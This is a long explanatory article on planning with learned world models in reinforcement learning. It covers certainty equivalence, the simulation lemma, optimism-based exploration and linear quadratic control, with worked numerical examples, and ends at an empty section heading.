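# Can learned world models be trusted for planning when transition probabilities are unknown?

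## Planning with a model that had to be learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act well by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or software that recommends drug doses. It makes a series of decisions and collects rewards, and each decision changes its situation, usually with some element of chance. An agent that knew the probability of every outcome of every action could work out good behaviour by computation alone. Most agents start without those probabilities. They can estimate them from experience and plan with the estimate, called a model or world model, or they can learn directly which actions bring the most reward, without a model. Errors in a model can ruin a plan made with it, but some have no effect on the plan.

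### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

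Suppose the owner of an ageing car decides each month, while it is running, whether to simply drive on or pay a garage for a check. A month with a running car is worth 10 and a check costs 3, so the reward is 10 for driving on and 7 for a check. The car breaks down with probability 0.2 after a month of driving on and 0.05 after a check. If it breaks down, the owner has no choice but to lose a month and spend 20 on the repair, after which the car runs again. Each month of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is therefore ten months, which is roughly how far ahead the owner needs to plan.

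A policy is a rule that gives the action in each state, such as "always have the check". The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from there on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the condition that the best achievable values must satisfy, known as Bellman's equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The equation has values on both sides, but one can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over until the numbers stop changing.

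If the owner always has the check, a running car is worth 58.4 and a broken one 32.5. These values satisfy the equation, since 7 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 58.4 + 0.05 × 32.5) = 58.4. Skipping the check for one month and having it every month after that gives 57.9, and never having it gives 54.2.

### Estimating the probabilities

Now suppose the owner does not know the probabilities 0.2 and 0.05. The simplest remedy is to record what happens and estimate them from the counts. For problems small enough to write down as a table, *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If the owner drives on in forty months and records eight breakdowns, the estimate is 0.2. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, and it approaches the true probability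 as the record grows.

The rule gives no estimate for an action the agent has never tried, so some convention has to fill the gap. One is to treat all next states as equally likely. Another, as Luo and colleagues describe it, is used by an algorithm called R-MAX, which assigns an action the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times, so that the plan leads the agent to try it. In both cases, the entry in the table is an assumption, but the planning computation uses it exactly as it would use a measurement.

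Counting transitions doesn't work when the state is a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Instead, a neural network trained on recorded transitions predicts the next state from the current state and action. When the outcome is partly random, the network predicts a mean and a spread.

Any such estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as whether this particular car will break down next month, and more data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true rate, such as whether it is 0.2 or 0.15, and it shrinks as data accumulates. The typical error in the estimated rate is about nine percentage points after 20 months of driving on, and less than one after 2,000 months.

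The most common way to plan with an estimate, called certainty equivalence, ignores this difference and treats the estimated model as the true one. One breakdown in five months and 400 in 2,000 both give an estimate of 0.2, so they lead to the same plan, though the owner has much stronger evidence for it in the second case.

People noticed the difficulty well before machine learning researchers studied it. Silver (1963), in the MIT thesis *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, observed that practically all applications of Markov processes took the probabilities and rewards as exactly known, and called this "a very debatable assumption". Statisticians had been developing ways to estimate the probabilities since the early 1950s, but their methods produced single values. Silver instead placed a probability distribution over the transition probabilities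 and updated it by Bayes' rule after each observed transition. In the thesis's main decision problem, someone can pay to watch a process before deciding whether to use it. A planner who relies on certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth, and so has no reason to pay for more data.

A decade later, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) added a worst-case version, in which the planner looks for the policy that does best when the unknown probabilities are as unfavourable as possible. Satia and Lave also computed the most favourable case, and used the two to put lower and upper bounds on the return in a Bayesian version of the problem. So the main alternatives to certainty equivalence, averaging over the possible probabilities and guarding against the worst of them, had both been proposed by the early 1970s.

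### Learning with and without a model

An agent that learns a model and uses it to compute its behaviour is model-based. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without estimating transition probabilities.

Q-learning is the standard model-free example. For each state and action, the agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate a little way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest Q in the state it reached. Suppose the owner's Q for driving on is 50, the highest for any action in that state. A month passes without trouble, so the target is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate becomes 50.5. Breakdowns lower it again. Over many months the Q values come to reflect the breakdown rate, although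 the agent never stores the rate itself.

A model is useful mostly because it reduces how much an agent has to learn from direct experience. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need many interactions with the environment to find a good policy, which is a problem when each interaction is expensive. Luo and colleagues add that a learned model can evaluate any policy, whereas a value function applies only to the policy that generated it. If the garage raises its price from 3 to 5, an owner with a model can change that one number, recompute, and find that the monthly check is now worth 39.2, compared with 54.2 for driving on. A Q-learner has to go through enough checks at the new price for its estimates to adjust. However, a model-based agent can act on outcomes that exist only in its model, while a model-free agent's estimates are based on outcomes that really occurred.

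An agent can use a learned model in several ways. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two of them by timing. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model while acting, to predict where each available action leads and choose the most promising one. Background planning happens when the agent is not acting, and typically involves generating synthetic experience from the model and training a policy or value function on it. The car owner would be planning this way if they simulated a thousand months with the estimated rates and ran Q-learning on the results. Errors in the model would then affect training, and could continue to affect the agent's behaviour long after the model was last used.

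The remaining route is intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself instead of receiving from a task. Murphy describes a simple version, an exploration bonus that is large for actions the agent has seldom tried. Other intrinsic rewards need a transition model. Some reward transitions that the model predicted badly, and others reward empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. Model error is a bigger problem here than in ordinary planning, because it can mislead the agent about how to reach a goal and also changes what the agent is trying to get.

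### What "world model" means in 2026

"World model" has become a fashionable term, and people now use it for different things. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's start-up, sorts current usage into renderers, which output images for people to look at; simulators, which output the state of a physical scene; and planners, which output actions. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Yann LeCun, another prominent advocate, thinks the term is turning into a buzzword. He defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

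Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of research object called "world models". They distinguish a broad definition, which covers any system that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires predictions that are conditional on actions and useful for judging them. Planning requires the narrow kind. A video generator with no input for actions may produce beautiful footage of a car on a road, but it cannot help the owner decide whether to visit the garage. The narrow definition is also close to the older usage. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition but reports that in model-based reinforcement learning the term usually means a learned transition model together with a reward predictor.

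### Three meanings of trust

Calling a learned model trustworthy could mean that it predicts values accurately, that it ranks plans in the right order whether or not its values are accurate, or that the plan it leads the agent to carry out does well in reality. Even with two states and two actions, a model can meet one of these standards and fail another. The table gives the car's true breakdown rates and two sets of estimates that an owner could easily get from a notebook.

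| Breakdown rates from | Driving on: rate | Driving on: value | Monthly check: rate | Monthly check: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.20 | 54.2 | 0.05 | 58.4 |
| 20 months of each | 0.30 (6 of 20) | 36.2 | 0.15 (3 of 20) | 37.9 |
| 50 months of each | 0.18 (9 of 50) | 58.2 | 0.06 (3 of 50) | 56.2 |

The 20-month record makes the car look far worse than it is. Its values for both plans are too low by about a third, but the check still ranks first, so the owner makes the right choice. The 50-month record gives much more accurate values, with neither off by more than 4, but it ranks the wrong plan first. The ranking depends on the difference between the two errors. The shorter record underestimates both plans, by 18.0 and 20.5, so most of the error cancels in the comparison. The longer record overestimates one plan and underestimates the other, and the two errors together exceed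 the true gap of 4.1 between the plans.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) states in general form that a model's error about a policy's value depends on an average of its one-step errors in the states and actions the policy visits, each weighted by its effect on later value. The error in comparing two policies is the difference between two such averages, so the errors they share cancel. Theorems that bound value error one policy at a time don't account for this cancellation, and can make a model look less useful for choosing between policies than it is.

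In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind adapted a video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would see after a given series of movements. They ran eight robot policies in this model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same policies on real robots. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but the model ranked the policies with good accuracy. An engineer could therefore use it to pick the best of the eight policies, but not to estimate how often that policy will fail.

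Errors can be less evenly spread than this. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports results for another video model, used as a baseline for its own, on eight policies whose success rates in a standard simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. Predicted and simulated rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the model underestimated good policies more than poor ones. The three best succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, and the model's estimates were too low by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, so it ranked the best policy below the other two. An average over all eight policies hides this misranking, which matters when the goal is to choose the best one.

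A model that correctly ranks the plans one has tested may still misjudge a plan one has not. Suppose a friend recommends a fuel additive that costs 1 a month. The owner has tried it for two months without a breakdown, so counting gives a breakdown rate of zero and a value of 90, well above anything in the table. But the additive is bad for the engine, and the true rate is 0.4. At that rate, two months still pass without a breakdown 36% of the time. The owner who plans by certainty equivalence buys the additive every month and gets 13.2, even if the model ranks driving on and the garage check correctly. Researchers call this model exploitation, where the optimiser selects a plan because the model overestimates its value. A wrong ranking, on the other hand, can do little harm. The owner misled by the 50-month record loses about 7% of the achievable value.

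Ariq and Ahmad found that in two simulated locomotion tasks, learned models that ranked existing policies well were still poor guides for improving them. The models ranked 45 policies with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten policies per task were then trained a little further inside the model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points in one task, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, and by 29 points in the other, where they had scored between 24 and 171. Policies exploiting the model's errors cannot fully explain these losses, because predicted returns did not rise on average either. Two tasks are also too few to establish how common such losses are.

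Few researchers check for this. Yu and colleagues reviewed roughly forty papers on world models intended for making decisions or producing robot training data. About a dozen tested whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly. Essentially none reported the difference between predicted and real value for plans optimised against the model, which would have exposed the fuel additive.

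## A two-action problem: how errors in estimated probabilities reach the plan

The car owner bought a harmful fuel additive because two months happened to pass without a breakdown. In a simpler problem with one unknown number, we can calculate how often this kind of mistake happens, how much worse it makes the outcome, and how far a predicted value can differ from the real one.

An agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1 per step, but each use has probability p of ending all reward permanently. The agent knows the rewards but not p, whose true value is 0.08. The discount factor is 0.95, so the effective horizon is 20 steps.

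Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. An agent that always takes the risky action collects 1 now and, with probability 1 − p, is still in business at the next step. Its value therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

At p = 0.08 this is 1/0.126 = 7.94, so the safe action is better. The risky action is better only if p is below 1/19, or about 0.053.

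Suppose the agent has a record of 25 uses of the risky action, taken from many runs because a failure ends a run. It estimates p by counting, then plans by certainty equivalence.

| Failures in 25 trials | Chance of this record | Estimated p | Predicted value of risky plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0 | 20.0 | Risky |
| 1 | 27.0% | 0.04 | 11.4 | Risky |
| 2 | 28.2% | 0.08 | 7.9 | Safe |
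| 3 | 18.8% | 0.12 | 6.1 | Safe |
| 4 or more | 13.5% | 0.16 or more | 5.0 or less | Safe |

The agent chooses the wrong action 39% of the time, and each wrong choice reduces the value obtained by 2.06. More data lowers the error rate slowly, and it is still 18% with 100 trials.

A model-free method would make the same error here, because the error comes from the data. If a Q-learner repeatedly replays the same 25 records with a shrinking step size, its estimate for the risky action settles where it equals the average target. With no failures in the records, that means Q = 1 + 0.95Q, so Q = 20, the same value the model gives.

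### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

Counting gives an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that the estimate averages exactly 0.08 over all the records the agent might have had. But the predicted value of the plan the agent chooses is too high on average, for two reasons.

One reason is the shape of the formula for V. An estimate of p that is 0.08 too low raises the predicted value by 12.06, while one that is 0.08 too high lowers it by only 2.99. Although the errors in p cancel on average, the predicted value of the risky plan averages 9.57 over all possible records, above its true value of 7.94. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) trace this bias to value being linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the transition probabilities. They add that small errors in the probabilities can have large effects when γ is close to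 one.

The other reason is that the agent chooses by predicted value. It follows the risky plan only when the plan's predicted value is above 10, which happens only when the record is lucky. In those cases the prediction averages 14.1, but the plan yields 7.94. Unlucky records don't offset this overestimate, because the agent then takes the safe action and gets the 10 it expected. Averaged over all records, the agent expects 11.6 and gets 9.2.

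Selection alone can cause the problem, as Mannor and colleagues show with an even smaller example. Two actions give rewards that are pure noise with mean zero, and the planner picks the one with the higher sample average. Each average is unbiased and there is no nonlinearity, but the higher of the two is above zero on average. The effect grows with the number of options. If the agent had ten risky actions instead of one, all with p = 0.08 and 25 trials each, the chance that at least one showed no failures would be almost three in four, and the agent would then expect a value of 20 from that action. Planning problems usually have far more than ten options. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that assign one action to each state.

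To see how much this matters with real data, Mannor and colleagues used the records of a mail-order clothing company that had to decide, on each mailing date, which customers to send a catalogue. They described each customer by how recently and how often they had bought and how expensive their purchases were, which gave 64 states. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, so they could treat a model fitted to all of it as the truth and see what happened when models were fitted to less data.

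Bias was negligible for the company's existing policy. They split the data into 250 parts and estimated the policy's value from each. The estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97, and the true value was $28.54. They then fitted a model to 1% of the data, some 1.6 million observations, computed the best policy according to that model, and compared the policy's predicted value with its value on the rest of the data. The prediction was too high by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59, or about $2.10.

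Their remedy is to evaluate the chosen plan on data not used to choose it. If the agent in the two-action problem tested its risky plan on 25 new trials, the average prediction would drop from 14.1 to 9.57. That is below 10 but still too high, because using new data removes only the selection effect. The remedy improves the forecast but not the plan. Even when Mannor and colleagues used a fifth of their data for planning, the resulting policy was worth about 0.9% less than the best one. They offer no general solution to this loss, because it comes from information missing from the data. Holding data back for testing also leaves less for planning.

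### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, answered the more general question of how far a predicted value can be from the truth, given the error in the transition probabilities. They called their result the simulation lemma. Their version assumes a limit on the error in each individual probability. The usual modern version uses the total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state. One can read δ as the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. For the risky action, which has only two outcomes, δ is the absolute error in p.

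Take δ to be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and suppose that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The proof compares the value of one policy in the real world, V, with its value in the model, V̂. Write P and P̂ for the true and estimated probabilities of the next state under that policy. Both values satisfy Bellman's equation with the same reward, so the reward cancels when one subtracts them:

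V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is the effect of getting the next state wrong once. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share δ of the probability can change the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second part is an average of the errors at the next states, which can't be larger than the largest error anywhere. Call that largest error E. Then

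E ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γE

and therefore

E ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

The bound includes the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because a wrong next state can lose a whole horizon's worth of reward, and the same error can recur at every step within the horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore makes the bound roughly four times as large. Errors in the rewards matter less because they add at most their own size times the horizon.

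For the record with no failures, δ is 0.08 and the bound is 0.95 × 0.08/0.05² = 30.4. The actual error is 20 − 7.94 = 12.06. Every policy in this problem is worth between 0 and 20, so a bound of 30.4 gives no information.

### A tight version

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found why the proof's error bound is too loose. The proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, without limit. With δ = 0.08, the total after 13 steps would be 1.04, although probability can't exceed 1.

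They instead keep track of the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. At the start the overlap is 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. After ten steps with δ = 0.08 the overlap is at least 0.43, so the model has misplaced at most 0.57, where the older argument would allow 0.80. Rewards are identical wherever the two distributions overlap. In the remainder, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The total error is therefore at most

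Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = γδ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards. One of the two factors of 1 − γ in the old denominator has become 1 − γ(1 − δ), which is larger and makes the bound smaller.

For the record with no failures, this gives 0.076/(0.05 × 0.126) = 12.06, which equals the actual error. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound can hold in general, using almost the same problem. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0, and the model and the world differ in whether the process can leak from the first to the second. The leak acts like extra discounting because the chance of losing all later rewards at each step lowers their expected value.

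Even a tight bound can exceed the actual error. With one failure in 25, δ is 0.04 and the bound is 8.64, but the actual error is 3.43. The error could reach the bound only if every step gave a reward of 1 in either the model or the world, which doesn't happen here.

### From value error to a bad decision

An error in value costs the planner nothing unless it changes the choice. Lobel and Parr give the standard argument for how much it can lose by following the model's favourite plan instead of the truly best one:

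loss = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the planner chose the plan with the highest predicted value. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in any plan's predicted value.

With no failures on record, the brackets are 0, −10 and 12.06. They add up to 2.06, the value actually lost by choosing the risky action. The general guarantee, twice 12.06, is more than ten times as large because it must cover a model that greatly overestimates the value of one plan, underestimates the other's by the same amount, and predicts nearly the same value for both. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to work out how far ahead a planner can look before such misrankings become serious.

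The bigger practical difficulty is that δ, the largest error over all states and actions, is hard to measure, as Luo and colleagues point out. They also give a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the data. This version has an extra term, which grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Searching for better behaviour is likely to cause such a departure, and so weaken the guarantee.

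Average accuracy can mislead for the same reason. A model that predicts the risky action will never fail is right 92% of the time, but its predicted value is two and a half times too high. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the model against an adversary that searches for the policy whose predicted and real values differ most. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

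### Planning less far ahead

The bounds in both versions of the lemma shrink quickly as γ falls, which suggests that a planner with a poor model could benefit from using a smaller discount factor than the one that really applies. Its plan would give less weight to later rewards, but it would also depend less on the estimated probabilities.

A variant of the two-action problem shows how this can work. Replace the risky action with a gamble that gives no reward at first. With probability q it leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise all reward ends. At γ = 0.95 the gamble is worth 19q. If q is really 0.4, that is 7.6, so the safe action, worth 10, is better. An agent with only five trials of the gamble will see three or more successes 32% of the time and wrongly take it. If the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.8 instead, it values the safe action at 2.5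 and the gamble at 4q. It then needs at least four successes in five to choose the gamble, so the chance of a mistake falls to 9%. The drawback is that if q were really 0.6, the gamble would be the better choice, but an agent planning with the lower discount factor would turn it down even if it knew q exactly.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as a form of overfitting. They count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given fixed rewards. At a discount factor of zero, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. As the discount factor rises, the set of candidates can grow but not shrink. In a problem with ten states and two actions, a discount factor close to one leaves at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 policies in the set,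 provided that the best available reward isn't the same in every state. A long horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, and more chances to find one that merely looks good in a small sample.

They also bound the resulting loss. Let γ be the true discount factor and g the one used for planning, and suppose the agent has n samples of each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than

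(γ − g)/((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + 2/(1 − g)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/η)/2n)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and Π is the number of candidate policies at g. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, and it vanishes when g = γ. The second is the cost of the poor model. It grows with g and shrinks with more data, so the best g should lie somewhere in between and rise as data accumulates. The bound is far too loose to pick a number. With γ = 0.99, g = 0.9 and 20 samples of each action in a problem of ten states, it exceeds 100, the most any policy can be worth.

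The experiments support the shape of the curve. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the states, and set the true discount factor to 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions). They then fitted a model by counting, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each plan did in the true problem. Loss was lowest at an intermediate discount factor, and this value rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. Even with 50 trajectories, the best planning discount factor averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

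These problems probably suited short-sighted planners. Because the rewards and transitions were random, few of the problems would have had a large reward that came only after a long series of unrewarding steps. In the original two-action problem, a shorter horizon does harm. The risky action has a larger immediate reward but its downside comes later, so an agent planning with a discount factor below 0.926 would choose it even if it knew that p was 0.08.

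One can choose the horizon in practice without knowing which kind of problem one has. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them, and scored the plan in a model fitted to the third. The discount factor that scored best on average did nearly as well as the best fixed choice for every amount of data. They caution that the scores are biased because value is nonlinear in the estimated probabilities. A single horizon may also be too crude, because a model can be accurate in some states and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much error accumulates around each state and sets the horizon there accordingly. The method learned policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free alternatives it was compared with.

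### Making unfamiliar actions attractive

So far the agent has planned from a fixed record. An agent that collects its own data can improve its estimates, but certainty equivalence gives it no reason to. If p were really 0.03, the risky action would be worth 12.7 and would be the better choice. A record of 25 trials would still contain two or more failures 17% of the time. The agent would then take the safe action forever and never collect the data that could correct its estimate.

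Kearns and Singh's E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) algorithm avoids this trap. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable, the state counts as known. The agent models only the known states, plus one extra state that represents all the others. Whenever it reaches a known state, it computes two plans. The first earns as much as possible without relying on any reward outside the known states. The second maximizes the probability of leaving the known states within T steps, where T is the horizon. The agent uses the first plan if it is nearly as good as the best achievable in the whole environment, and otherwise uses the second to explore.

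At least one of the two plans must be worthwhile. Suppose no plan confined to the known states comes within α of the best possible return. Then the best policy earns at least α of its return on paths that leave the known states. No path can earn more than G, so the best policy leaves with probability at least α/G, and the exploration plan leaves at least as often. The simulation lemma guarantees that these calculations are close to correct even though they use estimated probabilities. Each successful exploration adds a trial in an unknown state, and only a limited number of these trials can happen before every state is known.

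*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified this to a single plan. In the agent's model, any action it has tried too few times leads to a fictitious state that gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent always follows the best plan according to this model, and replans whenever it has tried an action often enough to replace the fictitious outcome with observed frequencies. It never has to decide whether to explore. If the plan leads it to try an unfamiliar action, it learns about that action. Otherwise the plan is nearly optimal, because it does at least as well as alternatives whose rewards the model overestimates. This kind of optimism was already popular, and Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it works.

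This is the reverse of model exploitation in the fuel additive example. In both cases the agent follows a plan because its model overestimates the plan's value, but the R-max agent keeps counting outcomes and drops the plan when the counts show that the estimate was too high.

### What the guarantees cost

Both algorithms guarantee that, with high probability, the agent's behaviour is close to optimal after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy. Kearns and Singh note that earlier results for general problems, including those for Q-learning, guaranteed good behaviour only in the limit of infinite experience.

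Random exploration can do far worse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a problem like a combination lock, where one action in each state moves the agent forward, all others send it back to the start, and the reward is at the end. A Q-learner that explores at random needs exponentially many attempts in the number of states, on the order of a million with two actions and 20 states. E3 needs only polynomially many attempts.

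These guarantees don't protect the agent in the two-action problem. An agent that treats the risky action as excellent until it has tried it 25 times will usually fail first, since the chance of 25 uses without a failure is only 12.4%. For discounted rewards, Kearns and Singh guarantee a near-optimal policy from the state in which the algorithm stops. If the agent has already lost all future reward by then, every policy is optimal from that state, so the guarantee holds trivially. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this limitation and consider their results interesting mainly for problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Optimism suits problems where the agent can recover from its mistakes, but planning for the worst case is the more natural choice where it can't, as in medicine.

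R-max also needs a lot of experience. Its proof requires it to try each action in each state about (4NT/ε)³ times, where N is the number of states, T is the horizon, ε is the permitted error and the highest reward is 1. With ten states, a horizon of ten steps and an error of 0.1, that is 64 billion trials of every action in every state. With a hundred states, it is a thousand times more. The threshold for E3 grows faster, with the fourth power of N.

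These figures reflect the proofs more than the algorithms, and a practitioner would use a far lower threshold. In a later analysis that Luo and colleagues cite, the total amount of data for R-max grows with the square of the number of states. But better proofs can't eliminate the data requirement, because *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) shows that every learning method needs a minimum amount of experience.

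When states are combinations of features, an algorithm can't be practical if the amount of experience it needs grows with the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million states, and camera images hardly ever repeat. Under E3 or R-max, no state would become known, and the agent would explore indefinitely. Kearns and Singh left such problems to future work. *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) took a first step by adapting E3 to problems where the similarity between states can be measured and experience in one state gives an accurate model of its neighbours. The amount of experience needed then depends on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the state space, rather than directly on the number of states. Someone must still supply the similarity measure and a method for planning in the resulting model.

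## Linear control and small tables: samples needed with and without a model

Linear control has infinitely many states, but an agent doesn't have to learn about each one separately. The same few numbers determine how the system behaves in every state, so each observation improves the whole model. Linear control is also simple enough that researchers have proved how much less data an agent needs when it plans with a model. The other setting with such proofs is a small table of states and actions.

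### The linear quadratic regulator

Suppose a controller tries to keep a room at a set temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is off target, and u the heating or cooling applied. At each step

next x = a·x + u + noise

where the noise has mean zero and variance 1. The step costs x² + u², so the controller pays for both discomfort and energy, and it aims for the lowest average cost per step. If a = 1, a deviation persists until the controller removes it. If a is larger than 1, the deviation grows by itself.

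This is the simplest case of the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. In the general problem x and u are lists of numbers, matrices A and B determine how they produce the next state, and the cost is any quadratic function of the two. The best policy always has the form u = −kx, where k is a fixed gain (a matrix in the general problem). Bellman's equation becomes the Riccati equation, which for the room is

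P = 1 + a²P/(1 + P)

The best gain is k = aP/(1 + P), and its average cost is P. For a = 1, this gives P = 1.618 and k = 0.618, so the controller removes about 62% of the deviation at each step.

When a is unknown, a controller can estimate it and plan as if the estimate were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. The true cost of a gain k is (1 + k²)/(1 − (a − k)²) if a − k is between −1 and 1. The table shows the result when the true a is 1.

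| Estimate of a | Gain chosen | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Excess over optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 1.370 | 1.707 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.538 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 1.3% |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 1.952 | 1.702 | 5.2% |

Doubling the error in *a* roughly quadruples the loss. The error affects the forecasts much more than the plans. With an estimate of 1.1, the controller overestimates its total penalty by 8%, but its plan is only 1.3% worse than the best one.

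The plan is good because cost is a smooth function of the gain and is flat near its minimum. The excess cost equals

(k − k\*)² × (1 + P\*)/(1 − (a − k)²)

where k\* and P\* are the gain and cost of the best policy. An error of 0.1 in a moves the gain by 0.085, and squaring that leaves very little. The two-action problem offered no such protection. There, an error in p either left the choice unchanged or cost the agent the full 2.06.

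Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that the same holds for LQR in general. If the estimates of A and B are within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². They also proved a version for controllers that receive only noisy measurements of the state. Estimation error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the excess cost is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and ten times the data cuts it by a factor of ten. An earlier method by Dean and colleagues designs the controller to tolerate model error, but its bound on the excess cost is proportional to ε, so guaranteeing the same improvement would take a hundred times the data.

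### When the error is too large

The condition that ε be small enough matters because a controller designed from an inaccurate estimate can fail to stabilize the system. Suppose the true a is 3 and the estimate is 2. The gain calculated from the estimate is 1.618, which would shrink each deviation to 0.38 of its size at the next step if a were 2. With the true a, the factor is 3 − 1.618 = 1.38, so deviations grow by 38% per step. After 20 steps they are about 650 times as large, and the long-run average cost is infinite.

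An overestimate of the same size does far less damage. With an estimate of 4, the system stays stable at four times the optimal cost. An underestimate of 2.4 also keeps the room stable, at five and a half times the optimal cost, but any estimate below about 2.35 makes it unstable. When the true a is 1, by contrast, every estimate between 0 and 1 gives a stable controller.

No single threshold works for every system, as Mania and colleagues show with a system in which the action has a very small effect. If that effect is estimated as zero, no controller can stabilise the modelled system, and the Riccati equation has no usable solution. Their threshold depends on the true A and B, so someone with only estimates can't check directly whether the guarantee applies. They note that Dean and colleagues' robust controller tolerates larger errors, which is important when uncertainty is moderate. Certainty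 equivalence becomes the better choice once the model is accurate.

### Learning while in control

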